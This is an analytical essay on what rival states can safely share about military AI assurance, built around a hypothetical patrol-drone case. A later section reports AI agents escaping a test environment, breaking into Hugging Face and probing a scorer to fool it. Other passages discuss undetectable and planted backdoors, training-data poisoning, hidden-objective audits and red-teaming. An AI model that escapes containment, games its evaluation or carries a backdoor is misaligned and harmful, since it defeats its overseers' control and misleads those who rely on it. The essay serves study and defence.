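Suppose B also flies a patrol drone, and A asks for the assurance file on that drone's recognition software. B could safely share some of the file, but other parts would improve A's drone or expose weaknesses in B's.

| Item in B's file | What A could do with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of the light, weather and ship types to test | Look for gaps in its own tests | Reveals nothing |
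| Number of error-free trials needed to support a claimed error rate | Plan its own trials | Reveals nothing |
| Method for testing operators under time pressure | Test its own operators | Reveals nothing |
| Labelled pictures of ships in spray and at dusk | Train its own model on them | Improves A's drone |
| Program that generates deceptive pictures | Retrain its model until they stop working | Improves A's drone |
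| Error rates for each condition | Attack in the worst one | Exposes B's drone |
| Score above which the drone reports a threat | Alter its ships until they score lower | Exposes B's drone |
| Limits on use, such as daylight only | Move its ships at night | Exposes B's drone |

Some items have more than one effect. The labelled pictures would improve A's model and also show A how sharp B's cameras are and how high the drone flies.

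How much the error rates would help A depends on how detailed they are. Suppose the drone recognizes 95 per cent of A's missile boats overall, but only 68 per cent of those it sees head-on at dusk. These make up a tenth of the test pictures, and it recognizes 98 per cent of the rest. The overall figure is of little use to A, but from the breakdown A would learn to attack head-on at dusk, when the drone will miss 32 boats in a hundred instead of five. Engineers need such breakdowns to understand how recognition software fails, so the most instructive part of the file is also among the most dangerous for B to share.

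B could share only the first three items, but even those would help A's navy fight, because A would waste fewer missiles in a war after finding and correcting faults in testing. Separating assurance knowledge from capability knowledge therefore does much more to protect B's secrets than to limit A's gains.

### Which areas of safety research carry the least risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, considers four risks of cooperating on safety research. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities for everyone, advance the rival's capabilities relative to one's own, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by tampering with shared tools. The paper assesses four areas of work against these risks: verification, protocols,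 infrastructure and evaluation.

They judge verification and protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim already made about an AI system. Confirming that a model trained on a particular dataset mostly supports what the other side has already said, whereas finding out what data it trained on would reveal something new. The two sides can also agree in advance what an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty did this by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may also notice how its owners guard it.

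Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues consider them low-risk because they mostly record what all parties already know. Nobody has to reveal a secret or give the other side access to an AI system.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses, and computers that run safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it tests. A test of whether a model produces false or biased content reveals little of military value, but a test of its skill at cyberattacks may reveal a good deal. Evaluators also develop techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and these can be useful outside testing. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" significantly improved language models' results on many tasks, and some developers have since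 built it into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluation. They also leave the benefits of each area to later research, so B can learn only so much from their ranking. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that the rival doesn't know, so they would be least useful to a navy that doesn't know how to test its drones. They could help more if the navy knows how to test but is rushing. B may also never learn whether A used its advice, and verification would help with that. Bucknall and colleagues suggest work on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, and in principle A could use such an audit to show that it had run the tests it claimed.

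### Measuring the link between safety and capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of general ability into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which is what the title refers to.

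The correlation with capability depended heavily on what each benchmark measured. It was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and −0.67 for a test of whether models avoid telling users what they want to hear. Results also differed between two measures meant to show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for being right, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

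The results most relevant to A's drone come from image recognition. Ren and colleagues measured the capability of 63 models trained to resist attack by their accuracy on a standard set of photographs. This accuracy correlated at 0.98 with performance on naturally difficult photographs. It correlated at −0.42 with resistance to tiny changes an attacker had calculated to cause errors, so the more accurate models tended to be easier to fool this way.

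The first result suggests that B can't do much to reduce the mistakes A's drone makes in spray and at dusk without making it better at recognizing ships in general. Resistance to deliberate deception looks easier to separate from general capability, but it would also stop B's decoys from working. A low correlation with general capability therefore doesn't make a safety property harmless to share with a military rival.

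Later studies of language models mostly found weaker links between safety and capability than those seen in the benchmarks that tracked capability in 2024. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by pressuring each model to make a false statement, then asking it neutral questions about the same point to establish what it took to be true. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models on their inclination towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability.

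Rabanser and colleagues compared models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were generally better at handling changed conditions and judging their own confidence, but they were often less consistent when they repeated a task. A military that buys a more capable model therefore won't necessarily get a more consistent one.

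Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give reasons to treat all such figures with caution. They compared scores on two knowledge tests with later behaviour in up to 22 models. Knowledge scores correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. When they expanded the group to about 40 models, the last two figures became −0.16 and 0.34, although the changes could be due to chance. The correlation between one of the knowledge tests and a model's ability to recognize harmless behaviour fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20. Under one benchmark's scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models.

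All these studies compare different models, but B needs to know what happens when A applies a particular safety method to its own model. A weak correlation is mildly encouraging, because it means that safety doesn't simply follow from capability and may respond to separate work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, supports this by reporting that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. B could test this more directly by applying the method it wants to share to one recognition model and measuring the changes in the number of wrongly labelled patrol boats and the number of missed warships.

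### If the rival will find it anyway

RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that secrecy only delays China, because its skilled researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers know. But it argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster.

If China will soon find a method anyway, sharing it would do little good as well as little harm. In the earlier illustration, B's help to A prevented accidental clashes, which benefited B by 0.3 units a year, but it also made A stronger in a deliberate war, which harmed B by 0.2 units a year. If A would have found the same method within six months, the benefit falls to 0.15 units and the harm to 0.10, so B still gains, but less. Sharing also does harm that doesn't depend on how long A would have taken, such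 as a political row at home or a secret that slips out in a meeting. If this harm comes to 0.1 units, B gains only if A would otherwise have taken more than a year to find the method.

A lead of a few months matters more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If A's navy retrains its recognition model every few months, a six-month lead in testing methods affects only one or two versions of the software. A discovery that makes AI models cheaper to run could have a longer effect, because A could use the savings to speed up its next round of research.

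A's researchers could work out for themselves how to test a neural network, and they might find weaknesses that both sides' systems share. But they would need to steal B's failure records or watch its drone in action to learn that the drone misses a third of the missile boats viewed head-on at dusk.

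## What could be shared, from norms to test and failure data

State B can help state A without handing over a whole assurance file. This help can take at least eight forms, from an agreed definition of a word to engineers from both countries building a system together. The table lists them roughly in order of how much the sharing state could lose.

| What B shares | What crosses the border | What A can do with it | What B reveals | How to check it |
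|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and norms | Definitions, statements of principle | Understand B's messages | Almost nothing | Watch how each side behaves |
| Policies and approval procedures | Who must approve a weapon, and when | Copy the steps | How long approval takes, and who can waive it | Compare with budgets and fielding dates |
| Test practices | A list of what good testing includes | Find gaps in its own testing | Its general priorities | Question the other side's testers |
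| Incident notices | Time, place, type of system, what B is doing about it | Wait before it retaliates | That a system failed, and how soon B noticed | Compare with radar and other records |
| Test methods and benchmarks | Procedures, scoring rules, sample tasks | Measure its own systems | Which failures worry B | Run the test on a public model |
| Software tools | Working code | Test faster, or reuse the code elsewhere | How B's programmers work | Read the code and build it from source |
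| Raw test and failure data | Pictures, logs, error rates | Correct its own weapons or exploit B's | Sensors and weak points | Match against its own observations |
| Joint development | People, designs, use of test sites | Build a better system | Most of the above, plus tacit knowledge | Work beside B's engineers |

The order is approximate. A notice about a real accident may embarrass B more than a benchmark made from pictures of ferries, although the benchmark is more technical. The least sensitive material is also often hard to check. A can write an excellent testing policy and ignore it, but B's engineers can run a benchmark from A and see whether it works.

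### Words, policies and practices

American and Chinese experts who have met for years to discuss AI and national security found early on that they lacked shared definitions and could not be sure what the other side meant. According to Brookings (2025), they wrote a glossary together, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing published in August 2024. Such a glossary is useful for phrases like "loss of control", which a drone operator may use to mean a broken radio link and an AI researcher may use to mean a system that resists correction. If one country's navy reports a loss of control, the other country's duty officer has to know which meaning applies.

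The Tsinghua centre, CISS, suggests organizing official talks around three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The sinking of B's patrol boat would count as a malfunction only if B believed A's account of it.

A state can easily fake policies and approval procedures on paper, but real ones have observable effects. If the state describes six months of trials and then fields each new drone two weeks after its first flight, a rival can tell that something is wrong.

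CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) is the clearest example of test practices that experts from rival countries have agreed on. It summarizes 22 practices, a list that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts finished in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial talks. Some are very general, such as the advice that testing "should be viewed as a continual process". Others give testers specific tasks. For example, test plans should "identify high risk catastrophic errors that could occur during operations" and include ways to prevent, detect and correct them.

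*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, validation and verification) describes the same practices in more detail. Militaries should test a system before and after deploying it, and again before moving it to a different environment. They should also find out how well operators can supervise it under operational conditions, and take special care with systems that keep learning in service, because such a system may reach a state that nobody has tested.

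A's navy could use the list to look for gaps, and a tester who took "real-world conditions" seriously might have thought of spray and dusk. But the list doesn't specify how many trials to run or how to choose the scenes. Under the fuller wording, militaries should keep the errors of generative AI in weapon control "within negligible limits", and each military has to decide what is negligible. Experts whose governments keep different secrets may have needed this vagueness to reach agreement.

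The experts also want governments to publish their criteria for deciding how rigorously to test a system and how severe an accident is. B would learn more from these than from a statement of principle, because they would show whether A treats the loss of a rival's patrol boat as a serious failure. Some material of this kind is already public. The US Department of Defense (DoD) released a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024), and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development.

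### Telling a rival that something has gone wrong

An incident notice can be useful before anyone knows the cause. The simplest kind is a signal that needs no telephone call. CNAS (2024) recommended that the United States and China create ways to indicate that they have lost control of an uncrewed system. Ships already do this at night, when a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and other ships keep clear. A drone could broadcast an agreed code. A state could abuse the code by sending it before a deliberate attack, so its rival would trust the code more if sending it gave the rival the right to shoot the drone down.

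In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body for such notices. The body would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for the two sides to notify each other, and review incidents. Their model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. In their view, precedent shows that such talks can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and each see some practical value in them. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, including A's drone.

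An earlier sketch by Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, explains what is wrong with the existing lines. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore preferred to put the new channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military ones. They wanted officials to use it regularly between emergencies. Notices would be voluntary and would contain technical facts, without intelligence or accusations. (The United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026.)

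Their definition of an incident fits the patrol boat case badly. It covers a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, and they would handle a state's clearly hostile acts separately. But after the sinking, B would be calling to find out whether the attack was hostile. The definition also leaves out near misses, such as the drone selecting the boat and the operator stopping it in time. The routine exchanges could cover these if A were willing to mention them.

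The person who answers also has to understand the message and know whom to tell. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models, and that China has a similar problem in a different form.

### Methods, benchmarks and tools

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, another IAPS paper, looked for safety topics that unofficial US-China talks could cover with little risk of spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous AI or revealing how capable each country's AI already is. Most of their list concerns governance, such as how to run outside audits and what each country has learned from regulating AI. The technical topics include three research areas that they expect to add little to a system's usefulness. They had advanced general-purpose AI in mind, but two of the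 areas apply directly to drones.

One area for sharing is multi-agent safety, the study of how AI systems interact. Guest and Williams mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which fairly simple trading programs interacted badly and harmed financial markets. A and B could build a simulator with fictional drones and look for rules that stop two patrols from provoking each other, such as slowing down when another drone approaches.

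The other is anomaly detection, which recognizes when an input is very unlike the training data. In A's drone, it could flag the boat with the new crane as unfamiliar and make the drone wait for an operator. This would prevent some mistakes without making the drone better at recognizing ships. In a war it might even be a handicap, because B could paint its ships strangely to make A's drones hesitate. (The third area, power aversion, aims to stop AI systems from seeking influence they don't need, and matters less for a drone that can only patrol and fire.)

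Even topics that seem safe to discuss can reveal what a state's systems can do. Guest and Williams warn that if a developer reveals it has begun testing for a dangerous capability, others may conclude that its systems now have it. If B's officers ask how to stop a group of drones from coordinating an attack without orders, A learns that B probably has drones that could do so. Guest and Williams would share methods for testing whether an AI system can evade human control, but would be more careful with tests of offensive skills.

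A more military example is a benchmark for crisis advice. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, report on tests of how language models respond to foreign-policy crises. The Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time, and two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so about as often. Developers have since replaced all three, so the figures are a poor guide to the models either military would use now, but testers can apply the method to newer ones. Jensen and Atalan want the American and Chinese governments to test any AI used for advice in a military crisis before they deploy it. The tests would look for a bias towards escalation, different treatment of different countries, and invented facts. Neither government would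 have to share code, classified data or details of how its military works.

A's scores would be much more sensitive than the method. If A's adviser recommends backing down in 70 per cent of naval crises, that figure would be very useful to B's planners. A could also train its adviser to answer the shared questions calmly without making it any calmer in a real crisis. Each side would therefore do better to write new questions using the shared method and keep its results private.

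The United States may have less to share than some proposals assume. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the Defense Department lacks standardized, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety.

Software tools save the recipient more work. B could give A a program that adds spray, dusk and glare to test pictures, and A could use it the same week. A could also use it to produce training pictures. Its engineers might trust the results without understanding what the program leaves out, and they would have to make sure it contained nothing harmful.

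### What a useful failure record contains

A tester learns little about a system's weaknesses from a thousand trials it passes. To understand the sinking, engineers would want the pictures the drone took in its last minutes, the label and score the software gave each one, and the software version. They would also want to know the light and sea state, what the operator's screen showed, how many seconds he had, and the drone's orders. The record should also explain what A changed afterwards and whether the change worked.

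Failure records also need to show how many times the system could have failed. Mislabelling ten boats in 500 encounters is dangerous, but ten in 50,000 may be better than a human lookout could manage. The records should include near misses too. If operators catch nine mistakes out of ten, a navy that investigates only sinkings discards 90 per cent of its evidence and gets the rest only after people have died.

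Militaries have good and bad reasons to hide such records. An enemy that reads them learns when to attack. It may also learn that a weapon works less well than feared, and Guest and Williams note that a rival with fewer doubts about a country's capabilities may act more boldly. But secrecy also protects the officer who approved the drone, the company that hopes to sell the next one, and a government that may owe compensation. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these reasons explains the secrecy.

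Some failures are never reported because the operator who noticed them expects to be punished. Civil aviation had this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

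The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots had been reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator, and NASA has no power to punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before returning the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name and telephone number. They remove the names of people and companies, reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour block, and often replace the airport with a placeholder. They keep the type of aircraft, the weather and the account of what went wrong.

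B could copy the promise not to punish, and its own navy would benefit even if no record left the country. The editing is harder to copy because NASA protects a person, while B also has to protect a weapon. B's fleet is small, and A watches it. Suppose B's drones fly 200 patrols in a quarter, and B releases a record of one failure, dated only by quarter. If the record also places the failure at dusk, and one patrol in eight is at dusk, only 25 patrols could match. If it includes heavy spray, and one in five of those patrols met it, five remain. If it also includes a lost radio link, there may be only one, and A can check its radar records to see where that drone was flying. Engineers need these details to learn anything from the failure, so B can't simply delete them.

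B could also make a record safer to share by waiting until it has retrained the model and confirmed that the fault is gone, since the old error rates are then much less useful to an attacker. Or it could work out what confused the software, reproduce the fault in a civilian model that recognizes ferries, and share the ferry version. This isn't completely safe, because different models often have the same weaknesses, but it keeps details of B's cameras and tactics out of the record.

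After a serious accident, the two sides would also have to agree on who investigates. The experts behind the 22 practices suggest standards for which incidents deserve an investigation, whether it should extend beyond one country's jurisdiction, what investigators may see and how much they may publish. If governments settled these questions beforehand, B would have some idea of what evidence to expect from A after a sinking.

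### A company's report on its own failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July and updated it on 29 July to name the outside experts who were helping. On 26 August it released a full technical report and summarized it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published their own analysis the same day.

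OpenAI gave a dated history going back to May, the causes it had identified and the changes it was making. It reported that agents given apparently impossible tasks and a great deal of computing time tended to turn to forbidden methods. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. This finding would be useful to almost anyone who tests AI agents. A rival laboratory could respond by giving its agents an acceptable way to give up, and the finding wouldn't help it build a more capable model.

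The report was also embarrassing. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company learned only about a week later that its agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. A navy could likewise be unable to send an incident notice because it didn't know its drone had done anything.

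OpenAI withheld some information, identifying the model mainly responsible only by a label. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the researchers gave the agents and contained no code, unlike the report Hugging Face had published in July. Without the instructions, outsiders can't judge whether they contributed to the failure. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts but asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July.

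Having several accounts of the break-in made it easier to understand. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Press reports had described the break-in as an attempt to find the answers. OpenAI, which ran the test, explained that its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to guard against, so the break-in gained them nothing.

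B could check A's account of the sinking in a similar way, by comparing the drone's log with its own radar records and the wreckage. This would expose a crude lie but might miss a careful one. OpenAI also had more reason to be open than A's navy would have, because it needs its customers' trust and its victim had already gone public.

### Where to stop

RAND prefers non-technical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a system has become dangerous, and lessons from running a safety institute. It values such talks partly because officials and experts who know each other could cooperate more deeply later. It also expects Americans to learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that even non-technical help might encourage a rival to take more risks, but such talks would generally leave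 out the most sensitive technical details.

Others would also share technical practices. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of best practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Knight and Singer (2026), in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, would have the two countries coordinate how to run safety tests but withhold the tests' contents. For instance, the two sides could discuss how to organize a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and how to use language models in that work, without revealing the specific attacks that succeed. They could also compare filters and other safeguards that sit outside a model, but would not share details of its inner workings.

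Knight and Singer support their case with American government research in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. They are writing about civilian AI, and under their proposal each country would still test its own systems. The United States does fully joint work with allies. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes agreements that let the United States and its allies use each other's test sites for a fee, run tests together and post staff to each other's facilities.

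Knight and Singer's distinction is harder to maintain in teaching than in writing. B could tell A to set up a team that tries to deceive A's drone, without showing A a deception that works. But A's engineers would soon ask for an example, and a teacher who always refused wouldn't teach them much. An invented case or an old, well-known attack might be a reasonable compromise.

Sheehan (2026) suggests a different test in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. In the earlier illustration, a 25 per cent cut in accidental clashes would lower the yearly chance from 1.0 to 0.75 per cent, saving B 0.25 units a year. If the gain in capability added 2 units to B's losses in a deliberate war, B would benefit overall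 as long as the yearly chance of such a war was below 12.5 per cent. But nobody can measure either percentage that precisely for a weapon, least of all a rival's. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests broader discussion of how to approach testing instead.

Under that fallback, a state can follow the norm and still miss dangerous errors. Suppose B persuades A to accept the norm that a navy must test its drones rigorously, but explains nothing else. A runs 3,000 trials in calm daylight without an error and concludes that the drone mislabels no more than one patrol boat in a thousand. But a tenth of its real encounters happen at dusk in heavy spray, where the software mislabels five boats in a hundred, so the true rate is at least five in a thousand. A followed the norm in good faith, but a one-page list of conditions to test would have done more to protect B's sailors.

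B would also learn less about A. Sheehan argues that a conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Specific questions work best, because any official can say that his navy takes testing seriously, but only someone who has done the work can explain how the testers chose their pictures or what they did about glare. Sheehan expects that without such exchanges, each government will assume the other is neglecting safety to win the race.

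An empty norm might even do harm. With a test report as evidence that the drone is safe, A's leaders might send it out more often, including at dusk.

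## Why a rival may fear that a supplied safety tool is sabotaged

Pakistan suspected that an American PAL in its warheads might include a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes this claim from a 2007 New York Times report. The reporters relied on current and former American officials, so this is an American account of what Pakistanis believed. The report also cites American legal restrictions as the reason Washington withheld the locks, so Pakistan's suspicion was probably not decisive.

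Pakistan's suspicion that a supplied permissive action link (PAL) could contain a kill switch was reasonable, because a PAL is designed to disable the bomb. The maker would have needed to add only one command, and Pakistani engineers would have had to find it.

### Two security products with hidden weaknesses

Pakistan was also a customer of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly controlled the company and rigged its machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) based this account on internal histories from both agencies, and American and German officials did not dispute the documents' authenticity.

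The machines scrambled messages, so a customer would notice nothing wrong in ordinary use. The agencies required weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error. When Argentina concluded in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, Crypto sent its scientific adviser, who was secretly working for the agencies. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Iran had growing doubts from 1986 but did not act until 1992, when it arrested a Crypto salesman. He did not know the equipment was rigged, so even an honest representative could not have vouched for it.

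The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA secretly co-owned for decades, because they suspected its links to the West. Russia and China would therefore have good reason to be suspicious of an American AI safety tool today.

The other well-known case involved a published standard. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and Dual_EC_DRBG was a procedure for generating them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard in 2006, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose two of the procedure's constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output.

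In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had sabotaged a cryptographic algorithm for generating random numbers, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) recounts. The NSA had also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the algorithm the default in one of RSA's products, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). RSA denied the report.

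NIST (2014) dropped the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. NIST did not accuse the NSA of anything in its statement, so the evidence of sabotage is weaker than for Crypto AG. The standard was public and outsiders explained the danger within about a year, but NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013.

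### What sabotage could look like in an AI tool

Suppose state B gives state A a filter, a small neural network that makes A's drones hold fire when a vessel looks unfamiliar. B could secretly train the filter to treat a particular deck marking as unfamiliar. In a war, B would paint that marking on its missile boats, and A's drones would circle above them without firing. A's engineers would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary caution, because the filter is meant to prevent attacks.

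A might also fear that a tool sends information back to B. Testing software handles camera pictures, error rates and the dates of new versions, all of which B would like to have. A can prevent most leaks by running the software on a computer with no network connection. But if the software crashes and A asks B for help, the fault report may contain some of the same information.

A test could also pass a drone that should fail. If 50 of a test's 10,000 pictures show missile boats head-on at dusk, a model that misses all 50 can still score 99.5 per cent. B has little reason to hide errors that would get its own patrol boats sunk, but it would gain in a war if A's drones failed to recognize B's warships. A therefore has more reason to trust B's tests for false alarms than its tests for missed targets.

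A benchmark can do harm without giving a false result. If every missile boat in B's pictures has the same tall radar mast, models that rely on the mast to identify the boats will score well, and A's engineers will choose one of them. B can then lower its masts before a battle. All the pictures are genuine and the scoring is correct, so inspecting the code would not reveal the problem.

B, in turn, fears that A will study the tool to learn how to defeat B's own systems. If B's drones use the same filter, A can run its copy millions of times until it finds what the filter misses. B could give A a different version, but A would then ask why B doesn't trust that version with its own ships.

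### What testing can rule out

A could test the filter before installing it, but there is a mathematical limit to what testing can prove. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a customer who lets a supplier train a model. A dishonest supplier keeps a secret key that lets it get the output it wants by slightly altering an input.

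If the customer can only supply inputs and read outputs, no efficient test can find even one input on which the sabotaged model differs from an unsabotaged one. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the saboteur's secret key. This holds for any model that classifies inputs, provided that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that almost everyone who uses the internet already relies on.

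For some simple kinds of network, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the customer can read every number in the model and all the training data. This requires the stronger assumption that certain mathematical problems used in newer forms of encryption are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

These proofs show only that undetectable backdoors can exist, and they assume that the supplier does the training. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, although the method works only for tasks with a fairly simple mathematical structure. But even if B trains the filter honestly, A's tests cannot prove that it did.

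Practical detection has improved, mostly for language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Customers of a secret weapons laboratory would probably have access more like the fourth team's.

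Microsoft researchers reported a scanner for backdoored language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It needs the model's internal numbers but no prior knowledge of the backdoor. Where the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 sabotaged models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, whereas an intelligence service could read about the scanner and design a backdoor to avoid it.

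A clean scan should reassure A more if the scanner can catch most of the backdoors that B's experts would build. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has sabotaged the filter, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If the scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent of the backdoors that B's experts would build, the chance is still about 15 per cent.

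Suppose also that an honest filter would reduce A's losses by 0.3 units a year by preventing accidental clashes, and that a sabotaged one would add 100 units to its losses in a deliberate war. If the yearly chance of war is 2 per cent, A gains from installing the filter only if the chance of sabotage is below about 15 per cent. Without a scan, A would reject the filter. It would accept the filter after a good scan, but might accept or reject it after a poor one.

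B may also pass on a backdoor without knowing it. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An outsider could corrupt B's tool this way before B gave it to A.

### What each remedy removes

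| Remedy | Fears it mostly removes | Fears it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open source code | Reporting back, crude disabling features | Backdoors in a trained network, misleading tests, study by A |
| Sharing the method, not the tool | Disabling, reporting back | Misleading tests and benchmarks |
| Rebuilding by A | Hidden code, backdoors planted in training | Flaws in the design itself |
| Joint development | Most hidden features | Study by A, a partner who controls the main choices |
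| Neutral third party | Open control by B | A third party that secretly works for B |

Open code works best when the program is short and many experts have a reason to attack it. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design as the new American encryption standard, after cryptographers from many countries had spent about two years trying to break the competing designs. The NSA later approved it for classified information, so a government can trust a foreign security design with its secrets. But Belgium is an American ally, and an encryption procedure is much easier to examine than a neural network. Even if B published the filter's code, most of the filter's behaviour would depend on millions of numbers that no reader can interpret line by line. Publication would also give A and everyone else a copy to study.

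If B shares only a method, no software from B runs on A's computers. The method may still leave out the conditions in which A's drone fails, but A can limit the damage by requiring its drones to pass both B's tests and its own. A bad test from B can then waste time but cannot get a drone approved that A's own tests would reject. This protection disappears if A drops its own tests to save money, which a navy in a hurry might well do.

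A can also rebuild the tool from B's description, using its own programmers, pictures and computers. The proofs about undetectable backdoors apply only if B controls the training, which it then does not. Russia did something similar with TOBOS, the monitoring system it built itself with American help. But a rebuilt tool keeps any weakness in the design. A company that wrote its own Dual_EC_DRBG software from the published standard could still inherit the suspect constants. Generating new ones would have been safer, and A should likewise question every fixed value that B recommends, such as the score at which the filter makes a drone hold fire.

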